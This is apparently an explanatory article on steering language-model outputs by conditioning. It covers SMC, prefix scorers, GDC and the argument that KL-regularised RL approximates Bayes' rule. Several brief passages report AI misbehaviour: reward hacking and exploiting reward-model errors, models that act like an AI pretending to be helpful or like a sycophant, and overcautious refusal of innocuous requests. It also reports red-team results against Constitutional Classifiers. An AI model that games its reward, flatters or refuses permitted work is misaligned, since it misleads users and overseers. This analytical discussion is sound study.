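| Well now | 0.395 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.371 |
| Well then | 0.263 | 0.333 | 0.26 | 0.248 |
| Average draws | 2.63 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

With only two draws, the weighted pick is still about halfway between the base model and the target. Like every method in the table, it scores a text only once it is complete, so it uses as much computation on bad texts as on good ones.

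### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weighted pick while the texts are still unfinished. The model writes a batch of texts side by side, known as particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished text by a token.
2. Weight each text by how much the new token has improved or harmed its prospects.
3. Resample, meaning draw a new batch of the same size from the old one in proportion to the weights. This copies promising texts and drops poor ones.

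A function called a twist estimates these prospects by forecasting the final score from the unfinished text. Zhao and colleagues show that the ideal twist is the average final score over the base model's possible continuations. FUDGE's prefix scorer is trained to predict the same average. If the base model chooses the tokens, each step multiplies a text's weight by the new forecast divided by the old one. At the last token, the true score replaces the forecast.

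Suppose the toy model writes 100 replies at once. About 50 start with "Oh", where the forecast is 0.26, and 50 with "Well", where it is 0.5. Resampling changes the split to about 34 and 66. After the next token, there are about 7 copies of "Oh lovely", 27 of "Oh no", 40 of "Well now" and 26 of "Well then". "Oh lovely" gets a weight of 0.9/0.26 = 3.5, "Oh no" gets 0.1/0.26 = 0.38, and the other two get 1. The weighted shares match the conditioned distribution.

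SMC has an advantage over guided decoding when the forecast is wrong. The faulty scorer that gave 0.5 to both "Oh" and "Well" made guided decoding produce "Oh lovely" too often. In SMC, the same scorer leaves 50 copies of each word. After the second token, there are about 10 copies of "Oh lovely", 40 of "Oh no", 30 of "Well now" and 20 of "Well then". Dividing their true scores by 0.5 gives weights of 1.8, 0.2, 1 and 1, so the weighted totals are 18, 8, 30 and 20. Dividing these totals by their sum, 76, again gives the conditioned probabilities.

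A poor twist therefore increases the computation needed but doesn't change the distribution that SMC approaches as the batch grows. A small batch may still be far from that distribution. With ten replies and the faulty scorer, there is a 35% chance that none is "Oh lovely", and reweighting can't add a missing reply. Without resampling, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that proposes the tokens.

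A developer can use guided decoding, rather than the base model, as the proposal that extends the texts. This makes good texts more common in the batch, and the weights correct for errors in the guidance. The combined method uses guidance to choose tokens and filtering to choose among texts.

### Learning the twists

Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to compute the twists, using a method they call contrastive twist learning. It raises the twist on the openings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on openings that the current twists weight heavily. The method minimises KL(target ‖ model) at every length, because an overconfident twist could discard openings that would have led to good texts.

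The first experiment was a search for rare bad behaviour, which developers need to find before they can train it away. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of samples to find one. Drawing a batch from the base model and choosing from it by weight generally found none. SMC with learned twists eventually came close to the target distribution even when the base model proposed the tokens. When the twists also guided the choice of tokens, SMC came close with a batch orders of magnitude smaller. Resampling then neither helped nor hurt, so nearly all the benefit came from guiding the choice of tokens.

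The twists also made it possible to measure how close other methods come to the target. This requires an estimate of P(a), which SMC provides as the product of the average weights from each step (0.38 in the toy model). Zhao and colleagues used such estimates to compare single texts produced by guided decoding with texts from models they had retrained using either PPO, which here minimises KL(model ‖ target), or distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises KL(target ‖ model). Each cell of the table gives KL(model ‖ target) first and KL(target ‖ model) second, and lower is better.

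| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance with contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Guidance with FUDGE's training method | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Retraining with PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Retraining with DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

The target for toxic stories was softer here than in the search for rare ones, weighting each story by its probability of being toxic. GPT-2 Medium generated the reviews. For infilling, the TinyStories model had to generate 15 tokens that would lead naturally into a given 10. Contrastive twists did best on reviews and DPG did best on infilling, where exact samples from the target were available for training. The tests used small, old models and a single prompt for each task, so they don't establish a general ranking. They show,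 however, that how a prefix scorer is trained matters a great deal, since FUDGE's training method left guided decoding further from the target than contrastive learning did in every column.

### Constraints on code and molecules

Some twists need no training because ordinary software can check an unfinished text. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced SMC for constraints that can be checked this way. They report that it takes about as much computation as beam search, a decoding rule that tracks several likely partial texts at once.

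The usual way to make a model write valid code is to give zero probability to any next token that breaks the grammar. This distorts the distribution over complete texts. Suppose a rule forbids "Oh no". After "Oh", the toy model must continue with "lovely", so the probability of "Oh lovely" rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Exact conditioning on the rule would give 0.1/0.6, or 0.167. SMC corrects the distortion by multiplying each text's weight by the total probability of the tokens the rule allows at each step. This total is 0.2 after "Oh" and 1 after "Well", so the weighted probability of "Oh lovely" is 0.167.

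In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) combined this correction with checks too slow to run on every candidate token. For data-science problems, they ran the unfinished Python program on a test case after each line and dropped it if it crashed. For SQL queries, they checked that each column belonged to the table being queried. Other checks simulated a robot-style plan or tested whether the start of a chemical formula could become a valid molecule. They used ten particles and resampled only when a few of them held most of the weight.

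| Task | Base model alone | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | 0.132 | 0.577 |
| Python for data science | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Questions to SQL | 0.531 | 0.620 |

The molecule scores measure drug-likeness and the others measure accuracy. In three of the four tasks, a small model with SMC beat an unassisted model more than eight times its size. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

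Much of this gain comes from extra information rather than better sampling. The Python filter ran programs on the test case supplied with the problem, and the planning filter simulated the known correct plan. The unassisted model could do neither. When Loula and colleagues removed components one at a time, the slow checks accounted for large improvements in every task except SQL. Correcting the distortion from the grammar brought only modest improvements. Resampling helped in every task except SQL. With resampling, SMC matched or beat weighted picks from finished texts in three tasks while using a tenth as many particles.

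Loula and colleagues also tested whether methods that approximate the target distribution more closely get better results. On one representative problem per task, the methods without the weight correction were significantly further from the target in KL divergence. Resampling brought the output closer on the Python and planning problems but made no significant difference on the other two. This supports treating constrained generation as conditioning, although four problems are a small sample.

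### Filters in use

Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reduced toxicity both by filtering a model's outputs and by filtering its training data. Automatic toxicity scores fell sharply, but people often disagreed with the remaining toxic ratings. Models trained on the filtered data also became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, because the toxicity classifier had treated some mentions of these groups as insults. An output filter built on such a classifier would probably reject harmless text about them.

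A narrower attribute can be easier to filter. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had a model continue stories and used a classifier to reject continuations in which somebody was injured. On ordinary prompts, the classifier reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. They could set a very strict threshold without much loss of quality, presumably because most stories can continue well without an injury.

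Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard a deployed chatbot against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another predicts, at every token as the model generates its reply, whether the complete reply will be harmful. This second classifier is a prefix scorer, but it stops the reply when the score crosses a threshold instead of steering the next word. Because the system refuses or interrupts instead of resampling until a harmless reply appears, some of the probability goes to refusals and interrupted replies, and the output distribution differs from the base model's distribution conditioned on harmlessness.

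In automated tests on types of attack prompts kept out of training, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of the prompts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase is an upper limit on the added false refusals, because some of the added refusals may have been correct.

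Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation by screening in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it is a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot has already computed while writing. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier, whose score the system averages with the probe's.

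If a harmless opening leads to harm half of the time, a forecast of 0.5 is correct and useful for guided decoding, but a filter that stops replies shouldn't act until the harmful part begins. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrate the training penalty on the tokens where their probe gives the highest scores for harm. They also average its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole reply blocked.

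| System | Added computation (older design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version with two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the filter ran alongside the live system to record what it would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new architecture therefore can't account for most of the apparent improvement, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Its saving in computation is much clearer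 than its effect on refusals.

In 1,736 hours of organised testing, outside testers found one serious weakness in the final version, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. One discovery is too few to show that this version is safer than the two-stage version without a probe, which had a rate of 0.009. The average refusal rate also doesn't show who is affected. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

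## The case that reinforcement learning is an approximation to conditioning

Guided decoding and filtering are meant to sample from the base model's conditioned distribution without changing its weights. Korbak and colleagues argue that the usual form of RL training has the same aim, although it is normally described only in terms of rewards. They begin with the case of a developer who maximises only reward.

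### Distribution collapse

If one text earns a higher reward than any other, the model with the highest possible average reward always produces that text, because any probability given to another text lowers the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two better-known failures of RL, a flawed reward and training that never tries the best outputs, because the optimum would still be a single text even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training sampled every possible text equally often. They consider this a bad result even if the text is the best one, because a generative model should capture a diverse range of text.

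They make a partial exception for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where a user may want only the best output. Even there, they see reasons to keep a full distribution. The spread of a model's answers indicates how uncertain it is, and a translation model's single most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) found that GPT-2 collapsed when they trained it with REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm that makes each sampled text more likely in proportion to its reward. In one run, the reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The base model used the word in about one text in 2,000. The trained model repeated it over and over, even though repeating it didn't increase the reward. Runs that rewarded "Vampire" and "Wikileaks" ended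 the same way.

These samples don't quite illustrate the proof. Many ordinary sentences mention Paris, and all of them earn the full reward, so a model that produced them in their original proportions would also have the highest possible average reward. Maximizing the reward didn't require the model to collapse, but the reward didn't penalize collapse either, and repeating a word is a safe way to make sure it appears at least once.

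### What the KL penalty changes

KL-regularised RL maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Write p for the base model, q for the model in training and r(x) for the reward of text x. Now define a target distribution g:

g(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

The exponential turns any reward, including a negative one, into a positive weight, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

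r(x) = β log g(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z.

The penalty is β times the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over texts drawn from q. Subtracting it from the reward cancels log p(x), which leaves

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p) = −β × KL(q ‖ g) + β log Z.

Z doesn't depend on q, so maximising the left side is the same as minimising KL(q ‖ g), and the best possible model is g. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. The short proof comes from *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022).

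If the reward is the logarithm of an attribute classifier's probability and β is 1, then exp(r(x)) is P(a | x) and Z is P(a), so the target is exactly the base model conditioned on the attribute. The toy model with four replies lets the reader check both sides of the equation. The figures in the table are rounded.

| Model | Average reward | KL from base model | Reward minus penalty | KL from target |
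|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.28 | 0 | −1.28 | 0.31 |
| Conditioned on friendliness | −0.72 | 0.24 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Always "Oh lovely" | −0.11 | 2.30 | −2.41 | 1.44 |

In each row, the reward minus the penalty equals −0.97 minus the KL divergence from the target. The constant −0.97 is the natural logarithm of 0.38, the base model's probability of producing a friendly reply. The collapsed model has the highest reward, but once the penalty is subtracted, it scores lower than the untrained model.

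Statisticians call this procedure variational inference. When they can write down a distribution but can't easily draw samples from it, they adjust a more convenient distribution until it is as close as possible to the one they want. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty turns RL into an approximation of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

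The value of β sets how much weight the evidence gets. Dividing the classifier's log-probability by β raises the probability to the power 1/β, so β = 0.5 squares it.

| Penalty | Oh lovely | Oh no | Well now | Well then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.395 | 0.263 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.019 | 0.357 | 0.238 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

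At β = 0.1, the target has almost collapsed. The penalty therefore preserves diversity only if it is strong enough relative to the scale of the rewards.

The target also depends on the form of the reward. If the developer used the friendliness score itself instead of its logarithm, with β = 1, "Oh no" would have probability 0.292 in the target instead of 0.105. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor.

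All-or-nothing attributes are harder to handle this way. Suppose a rule forbids "Oh no". The reward for "Oh no" is then the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so any model that gives "Oh no" even the slightest probability has an average reward of minus infinity. Language models typically give every text some probability, so a nearly perfect model and a terrible one get the same score. Developers can use rewards of 1 and 0 instead, but with β = 0.5 the target distribution still gives "Oh no" a probability of 0.083. Lowering β brings this closer to zero but also weakens the penalty that keeps the permitted replies in their original proportions. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard objective can't directly target the distribution that an exact filter would give.

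### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the derivation that aligning a model involves two separate jobs, which they call modelling (choosing the target distribution) and inference (producing text from it). KL-regularised RL does the inference by searching for weights that bring the model's distribution close to the target. Guided decoding and filtering do the inference during generation.

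This separates choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. When a toxicity classifier mistakes mentions of a minority group for insults, the target is wrong, and a more accurate sampler will reproduce the mistake more closely. When guided decoding squares its forecast at each token and makes "Oh lovely" rarer, the target may be fine but the method misses it. KL-regularised RL with β = 0.5 aims at the distribution that this kind of guidance misses, in which the score is squared for whole replies. A developer could also use a slow, accurate sampler such as SMC to inspect a proposed target before training a model towards it.

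Their example of modelling is a chatbot that must never curse, with the target p(x) × b(x) / Z. The paper mistakenly sets b(x) to 1 if x contains a curse and to 0 otherwise, which would produce a chatbot that always curses. The next sentence in the paper gives texts with curses probability zero, and Khalifa and colleagues, whose formula this is, set b(x) to 1 when a text satisfies the constraint. Korbak repeats the inverted definition in his thesis.

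### Generative distributional control

If conditioning explains why KL-regularised RL works, then training a model towards the same kind of target without maximising a reward should also work. Khalifa and colleagues introduced a method that does this, generative distributional control (GDC). The developer specifies what share of the outputs should have each property, and the target is the distribution that meets these goals with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

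Suppose half of the toy model's replies should contain "lovely", up from a tenth. GDC multiplies the weight of "Oh lovely" by nine, then rescales all four probabilities to sum to 1. This gives "Oh lovely" a probability of 0.5 and the other three replies 0.222, 0.167 and 0.111, in the same ratio as before. For a real model, GDC finds the multipliers from a large sample of the base model's texts. If every output must have a property, GDC gives zero probability to texts without it.

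GDC approaches its target with DPG, which minimises KL(target ‖ model), the opposite order from KL-regularised RL. In its simplest form, DPG samples texts from the model and makes each more likely in proportion to a weight, P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the target probability before division by Z and q(x) is the model's current probability. For friendliness, P("Oh lovely") is 0.09, so the reply's weight is 0.9 when the model produces it a tenth of the time and 0.18 when the model produces it half the time. REINFORCE would reward it with 0.9 however common it became.

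GDC can't be maximising this weight, although it looks like a reward, because its average is Z (0.38 in the toy model) for any model that gives some probability to all four replies. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues used this fact by subtracting Z from the weight. Training then makes "Oh lovely" more likely when its probability is below the conditioned value of 0.237 and less likely when it is above. RL algorithms often subtract an average reward to reduce the noise in training, and the subtraction helped here too. When the goal was for every text to contain "amazing", the improved method needed about a million samples to get the word into half of its texts, using batches of 256. Without the subtraction, GDC never got that far at that batch size.

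In KL-regularised RL, the reward including the KL penalty depends on the model's own probabilities. Korbak's thesis gives this as a reason not to regard the objective as a standard RL objective. But Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that the extra gradient term created by this dependence averages to zero, so an ordinary RL algorithm can, without modification, optimise the objective. The corresponding term for GDC doesn't average to zero.

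Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with RL in 17 experiments on GPT-2, in which every output had to contain a given word or a word from a topic list, or satisfy a classifier. REINFORCE quickly reached the maximum reward but moved very far from the base model. The KL-penalised PPO that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019 reached slightly higher reward than GDC, but its outputs were less diverse and its training was much less stable. GDC came closest to the target and had the best diversity overall, though some of its texts still broke the rule when training stopped.

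One of the 17 runs trained a model to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". Of 10,000 samples from the KL-penalised model, 4,418 were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and 3,560 were another sentence. The penalty's target can't explain this, because with a pass-or-fail reward it multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor. Two sentences could fill 80% of the target only if they already made up at least that share of the base model's very positive texts. Training much more likely failed to reach the target. Korbak and colleagues would call this a failure of inference, which their derivation doesn't rule out.

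Khalifa and colleagues also used GDC to change the mix of subjects in short biographies. Their base model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and few of the biographies it generated were about women. The table shows three of their six experiments.

| Experiment | Property | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance women and men | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
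| Change four professions at once | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every share moved toward its goal, but several stayed far from it. Science, the rarest property, fell furthest short in both experiments that used it.

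Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that reward maximisation can't handle goals like these, because a reward is assigned to one text at a time and "half of the biographies" describes a collection. That is true of rewards as developers normally write them, but once GDC has found its multipliers, their logarithms can serve as rewards. A reward of log 9 for "lovely", with β = 1, gives KL-regularised RL the same target as the toy example above. For goals of this kind, GDC's advantage is that developers can state the goal directly and the method computes the multipliers.

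### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues argue that RL degenerates without KL minimisation, while GDC minimises KL without RL and works well. They call this a double dissociation, a term from psychology for evidence that two functions are separate because each can fail without the other. They infer that KL-regularised RL works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

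There is good evidence for the first half, at least when training continues long enough. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports, from theory and experiments, that output diversity keeps declining when RL has no KL term. If the base model is already capable, adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. It may also limit how much a weak model improves. Developers can instead leave out the penalty and stop training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues cite evidence that this works about as well as an explicit penalty. They regard early stopping as an implicit form of KL regularisation, though they don't believe the proof of equivalence with Bayes' rule extends to it.

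A fall in diversity isn't always a loss, either. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model that stops giving wrong answers produces a narrower range of outputs even if its correct answers are as varied as before. An ordinary KL penalty discourages both the removal of wrong answers and changes in the distribution of correct ones. The paper also tests a penalty that applies only to changes in the distribution of correct answers, and it did better on mathematics datasets than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

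There is less evidence for the second half. GDC's results come from small models, and it often missed its goals. Korbak and colleagues also count ordinary supervised training, which minimises KL(data ‖ model), but that requires a set of good examples. Minimising KL(target ‖ model) ideally requires samples from the target, which are usually unavailable, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites this as an obstacle to using that objective to prevent collapse in models trained for reasoning. DPG instead reweights texts from another distribution, but this is inefficient when that distribution rarely produces texts that are likely under the target.

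Broader coverage also isn't always useful. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a penalty on KL(model ‖ base) worked better for mathematics than one on KL(base ‖ model), probably because the second kept the answers too random. That experiment varied the penalty, not the measure of distance from the target, so it doesn't test GDC directly.

Even if both halves of the argument hold, they don't fully support the conclusion. In KL-regularised RL, maximising the penalised reward is the same operation as minimising divergence from the target, so the method's success isn't evidence for one description over the other. Minimising divergence also requires a defined target, and without a reward that target is the base model. The evidence does support the narrower claim that maximising reward is neither enough on its own nor the only way to control a model. Defenders of RL also dispute the premise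 that a model should keep its diversity when one answer is best.

Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and it is little help in choosing settings such as β. They also acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bayes' rule doesn't correct for this, because applying it assumes the reward is sound evidence.

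### Conditioning a predictive model

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether RL amounts to conditioning because the answer matters for safety. Their chapter is part of a series that treats a pre-trained language model as a predictor of the world, which developers could use to predict what would be observed under a given condition. They argue that a model that only predicts what trustworthy people would write might be as safe as one trained to imitate those people. It could also be more capable, because it could predict people more able than any in its training data.

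A prompt can supply the condition "we observe this text". Some useful conditions are less direct, such as "we observe some text that meets these criteria", and RL can express them by rewarding any text that meets the criteria. But RL might turn the predictor into something else, such as an agent that pursues goals. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is that the trained model is still a predictor, whose distribution is a conditioned version of the original. They say that if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

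Even then, developers might not know which condition they had imposed. A model trained to be helpful might behave as if it were predicting "a very helpful AI", "an AI pretending to be helpful" or "helpful text". All three could receive the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour later. Similarly, rewarding a model for beautiful camera images could condition it on the world being more beautiful, on the images matching one rater's tastes, or on the images coming from a sycophant who wants that rater's approval.

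In the derivation, the base model and a reward for every possible text determine a single target, but training scores only the texts it samples. The model's behaviour on other texts depends on how it generalises, and several conditions that differ on those texts may fit the training rewards equally well.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the reward easier to interpret. People could estimate the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and the developer could use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The target would then correspond to a condition that someone can state. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least limiting the reward's range, which restricts how far training can move the model from its original distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the relative probability of two texts can change by a factor of at most e²,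 or about 7.4.

They also regard distribution collapse as a warning that a model may have departed from the target in the proof in less visible ways too. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may start refusing innocuous requests, which it wouldn't do if it had reached that target. But they don't think collapse is necessarily bad for safety. Pre-training only weakly penalises a model for assigning probability to text that nobody would write, and a model that spreads its probability less widely might produce less of that text.

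## The case that reinforcement learning is the right framework

Korbak and colleagues argue that RL is "not an adequate formal framework" for aligning language models, mainly because a reward maximiser collapses onto its best output. Korbak also posted the argument on a forum, where several readers replied that collapse can be what a developer should want. A model that fixes code or books a flight has to choose one option, and if one is best, choosing any other is a mistake. Even if the toy model's friendliness scores captured everything a user cared about, conditioning would still make it give its worst reply, "Oh no", about one time in ten.

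### When one answer is best

Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are. It is the average of −log q(x) over texts x drawn from the model q, and is zero if the model always writes the same text. One reader argued that training should often push entropy towards zero, because the best action isn't random. Another said that a spread of possibilities is useful for predicting the weather but not for finding the shortest path through a maze. Even a weather forecast doesn't strictly require random outputs, since a model with zero entropy can still write "70% chance of rain".

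Suppose a bug has one of two causes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each cause needs a different fix. With one attempt, a model that always tries the more likely fix succeeds 70% of the time, while a model that picks a fix at random with those same probabilities succeeds 58% of the time.

Variety becomes useful when the model gets two attempts. If it remembers the first, it should try each fix once and always succeed. If it has no memory, its best strategy is to choose between them at random with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which succeeds 79% of the time. The reader who favoured low entropy made both points. A developer who wants variety can reward the model for solving the problem given that its earlier attempts failed, so a near-copy of a failed attempt gets little reward. This is a much more direct way to get ten different ideas than keeping the model close to internet text.

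In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page of his forum comments, Korbak answers that internet text contains human knowledge, ways of reasoning and values, so staying near it may be worthwhile in itself. It also means that the reward model has to be reliable only on text that resembles the web. He adds that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Another reader thought this mattered most for qualities that people may never learn to judge reliably, such as truthfulness on hard questions.

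His reply defends a weaker claim than the original. Korbak and colleagues had said that collapse would be bad even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, but the reply relies on the reward being imperfect. For tasks with a single best answer, the readers have the better argument on the original claim.

### The KL penalty as a practical device

In the Bayesian account, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into conditioning. The reader who favoured low entropy wanted the penalty for two practical reasons. It keeps the model trying varied outputs, which matters because RL can reinforce only what the model samples. It also slows the model's changes, so that developers can keep the reward model accurate on the kinds of text the model now writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the penalty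 as protection against lost fluency and reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

A KL penalty does not always protect against errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large overestimates are too common, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

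Developers have often used the penalty to control how fast or how far the model moves. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues set β in their 2019 work. They chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the model had drifted too far and lowering it when the model had not moved far enough. In the Bayesian account, β expresses how much weight the evidence deserves, and nobody would normally settle that by deciding in advance how far to change their mind. The mathematics still allows this approach, because the distribution with the highest reward at a given KL divergence is also the target for some fixed β.

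The Bayesian account fits less well when the reference model changes. Lambert says developers can measure the penalty from an earlier RL checkpoint instead of the instruction-tuned model. If they replace the reference with the newly trained model after each round, every round applies the same evidence again. In the toy model, with β = 1 and the logarithm of the friendliness score as the reward, the first round gives "Oh lovely" a probability of 0.237. The second round raises this to 0.386 and the tenth to 0.986, assuming each round reaches its target. Ten rounds with β = 1 give the same probabilities as one round with β = 0.1, so the penalty limits how much the model changes per round but no longer determines the final result.

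One reader of Korbak's post said that a well-tuned PPO can do without the KL penalty, because clipping already limits how fast the model changes. Korbak agreed that this was plausible, but replied that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so training is still a Bayesian update of the base model. However, clipping compares the model with the version that generated the latest batch, not with the base model. If each batch multiplies a token's probability by 1.2, a token that starts at 10% reaches 89% after twelve batches. The total change therefore depends on when the developer stops training, so Korbak's reply is more convincing for short training runs than for long ones.

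*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes collapse to the way PPO updates a model. In its example, a model chooses between pizza and cookies, and cookies earn a slightly higher reward. PPO keeps updating the model until it always chooses cookies. An altered update, called ACTDE, settles at 73% cookies and 27% pizza, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the rewards. This is the KL-regularised target with β = 1 for a base model that gives both equal probability, but ACTDE reaches it without a KL term. In early results from Michael Einhorn on a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, ACTDE also kept a mixture of actions where PPO did not. Someone who wants the model to make the best decision would still question why it should ever choose the option with the lower reward.

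### Tools, people and luck

The argument for treating the model as a decision-maker is strongest when something outside the model affects the result. Nothing outside the model affects it when the model solves a mathematics problem with a check at the end. Clay and colleagues say that the token-by-token decision process then reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice and one reward for each prompt. The whole answer can count as the choice, so a distribution over answers describes everything that matters.

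When a model converses with a person or queries a search engine, the next state (the text so far) also depends on the responses it receives. The probability of a complete episode is then the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and of those responses, and training can change only the probabilities of the choices. Clay and colleagues add that a long conversation could involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier RL successes.

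Suppose a model must choose between two sources for an answer. A database always leads to an adequate answer, which earns a reward of 2. A forum leads to an excellent answer a quarter of the time, which earns 4, and otherwise to nothing useful, which earns 0. The forum's average reward is therefore 1, half the database's. The base model chooses each source half the time.

Conditioning on reward with β = 1 multiplies the probability of each complete episode by e raised to its reward. The database episode gets a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69. The lucky forum episode gets 0.125 × e⁴ = 6.82, and the unlucky one gets 0.375 × 1 = 0.375. After dividing by the total, 66% of the conditioned episodes are forum episodes. In 95% of those, the forum has an excellent answer, although in reality it has one only 25% of the time.

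| Method | Chooses database | Chooses forum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Choices taken from conditioned episodes | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| KL-regularised RL, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Reward alone | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A model that copied the choices in the conditioned episodes would do worse than the base model, because conditioning makes the forum look like a better choice than it is by selecting episodes where luck followed it. The problem is milder when every success counts equally. Conditioning then favours the source that succeeds more often, although the conditioned episodes still involve more luck than the model will have.

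Korbak raised this problem himself in a comment. He called it an optimism bias because the model in effect assumes that the best next state will always occur, however unlikely. He pointed to Levine's tutorial on control as inference, which treats decision-making as a probability problem. The tutorial's remedy is to hold the outside world's probabilities fixed and adjust only the model's choices to bring the distribution over episodes as close as possible to the target. The fixed probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel in the KL divergence, so the remaining objective is the average reward minus the KL divergence between the new choices and the old.

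This is again KL-regularised RL, which weights each of the two sources by e raised to its average reward, giving e² = 7.39 for the database and e¹ = 2.72 for the forum. The best model still has a KL divergence of 0.77 from the conditioned distribution, because the model's choices cannot improve the forum. Korbak and colleagues' derivation therefore still holds as an account of approximate inference, but when the outside world is random, the optimum of KL-regularised RL is no longer the base model's conditioned distribution.

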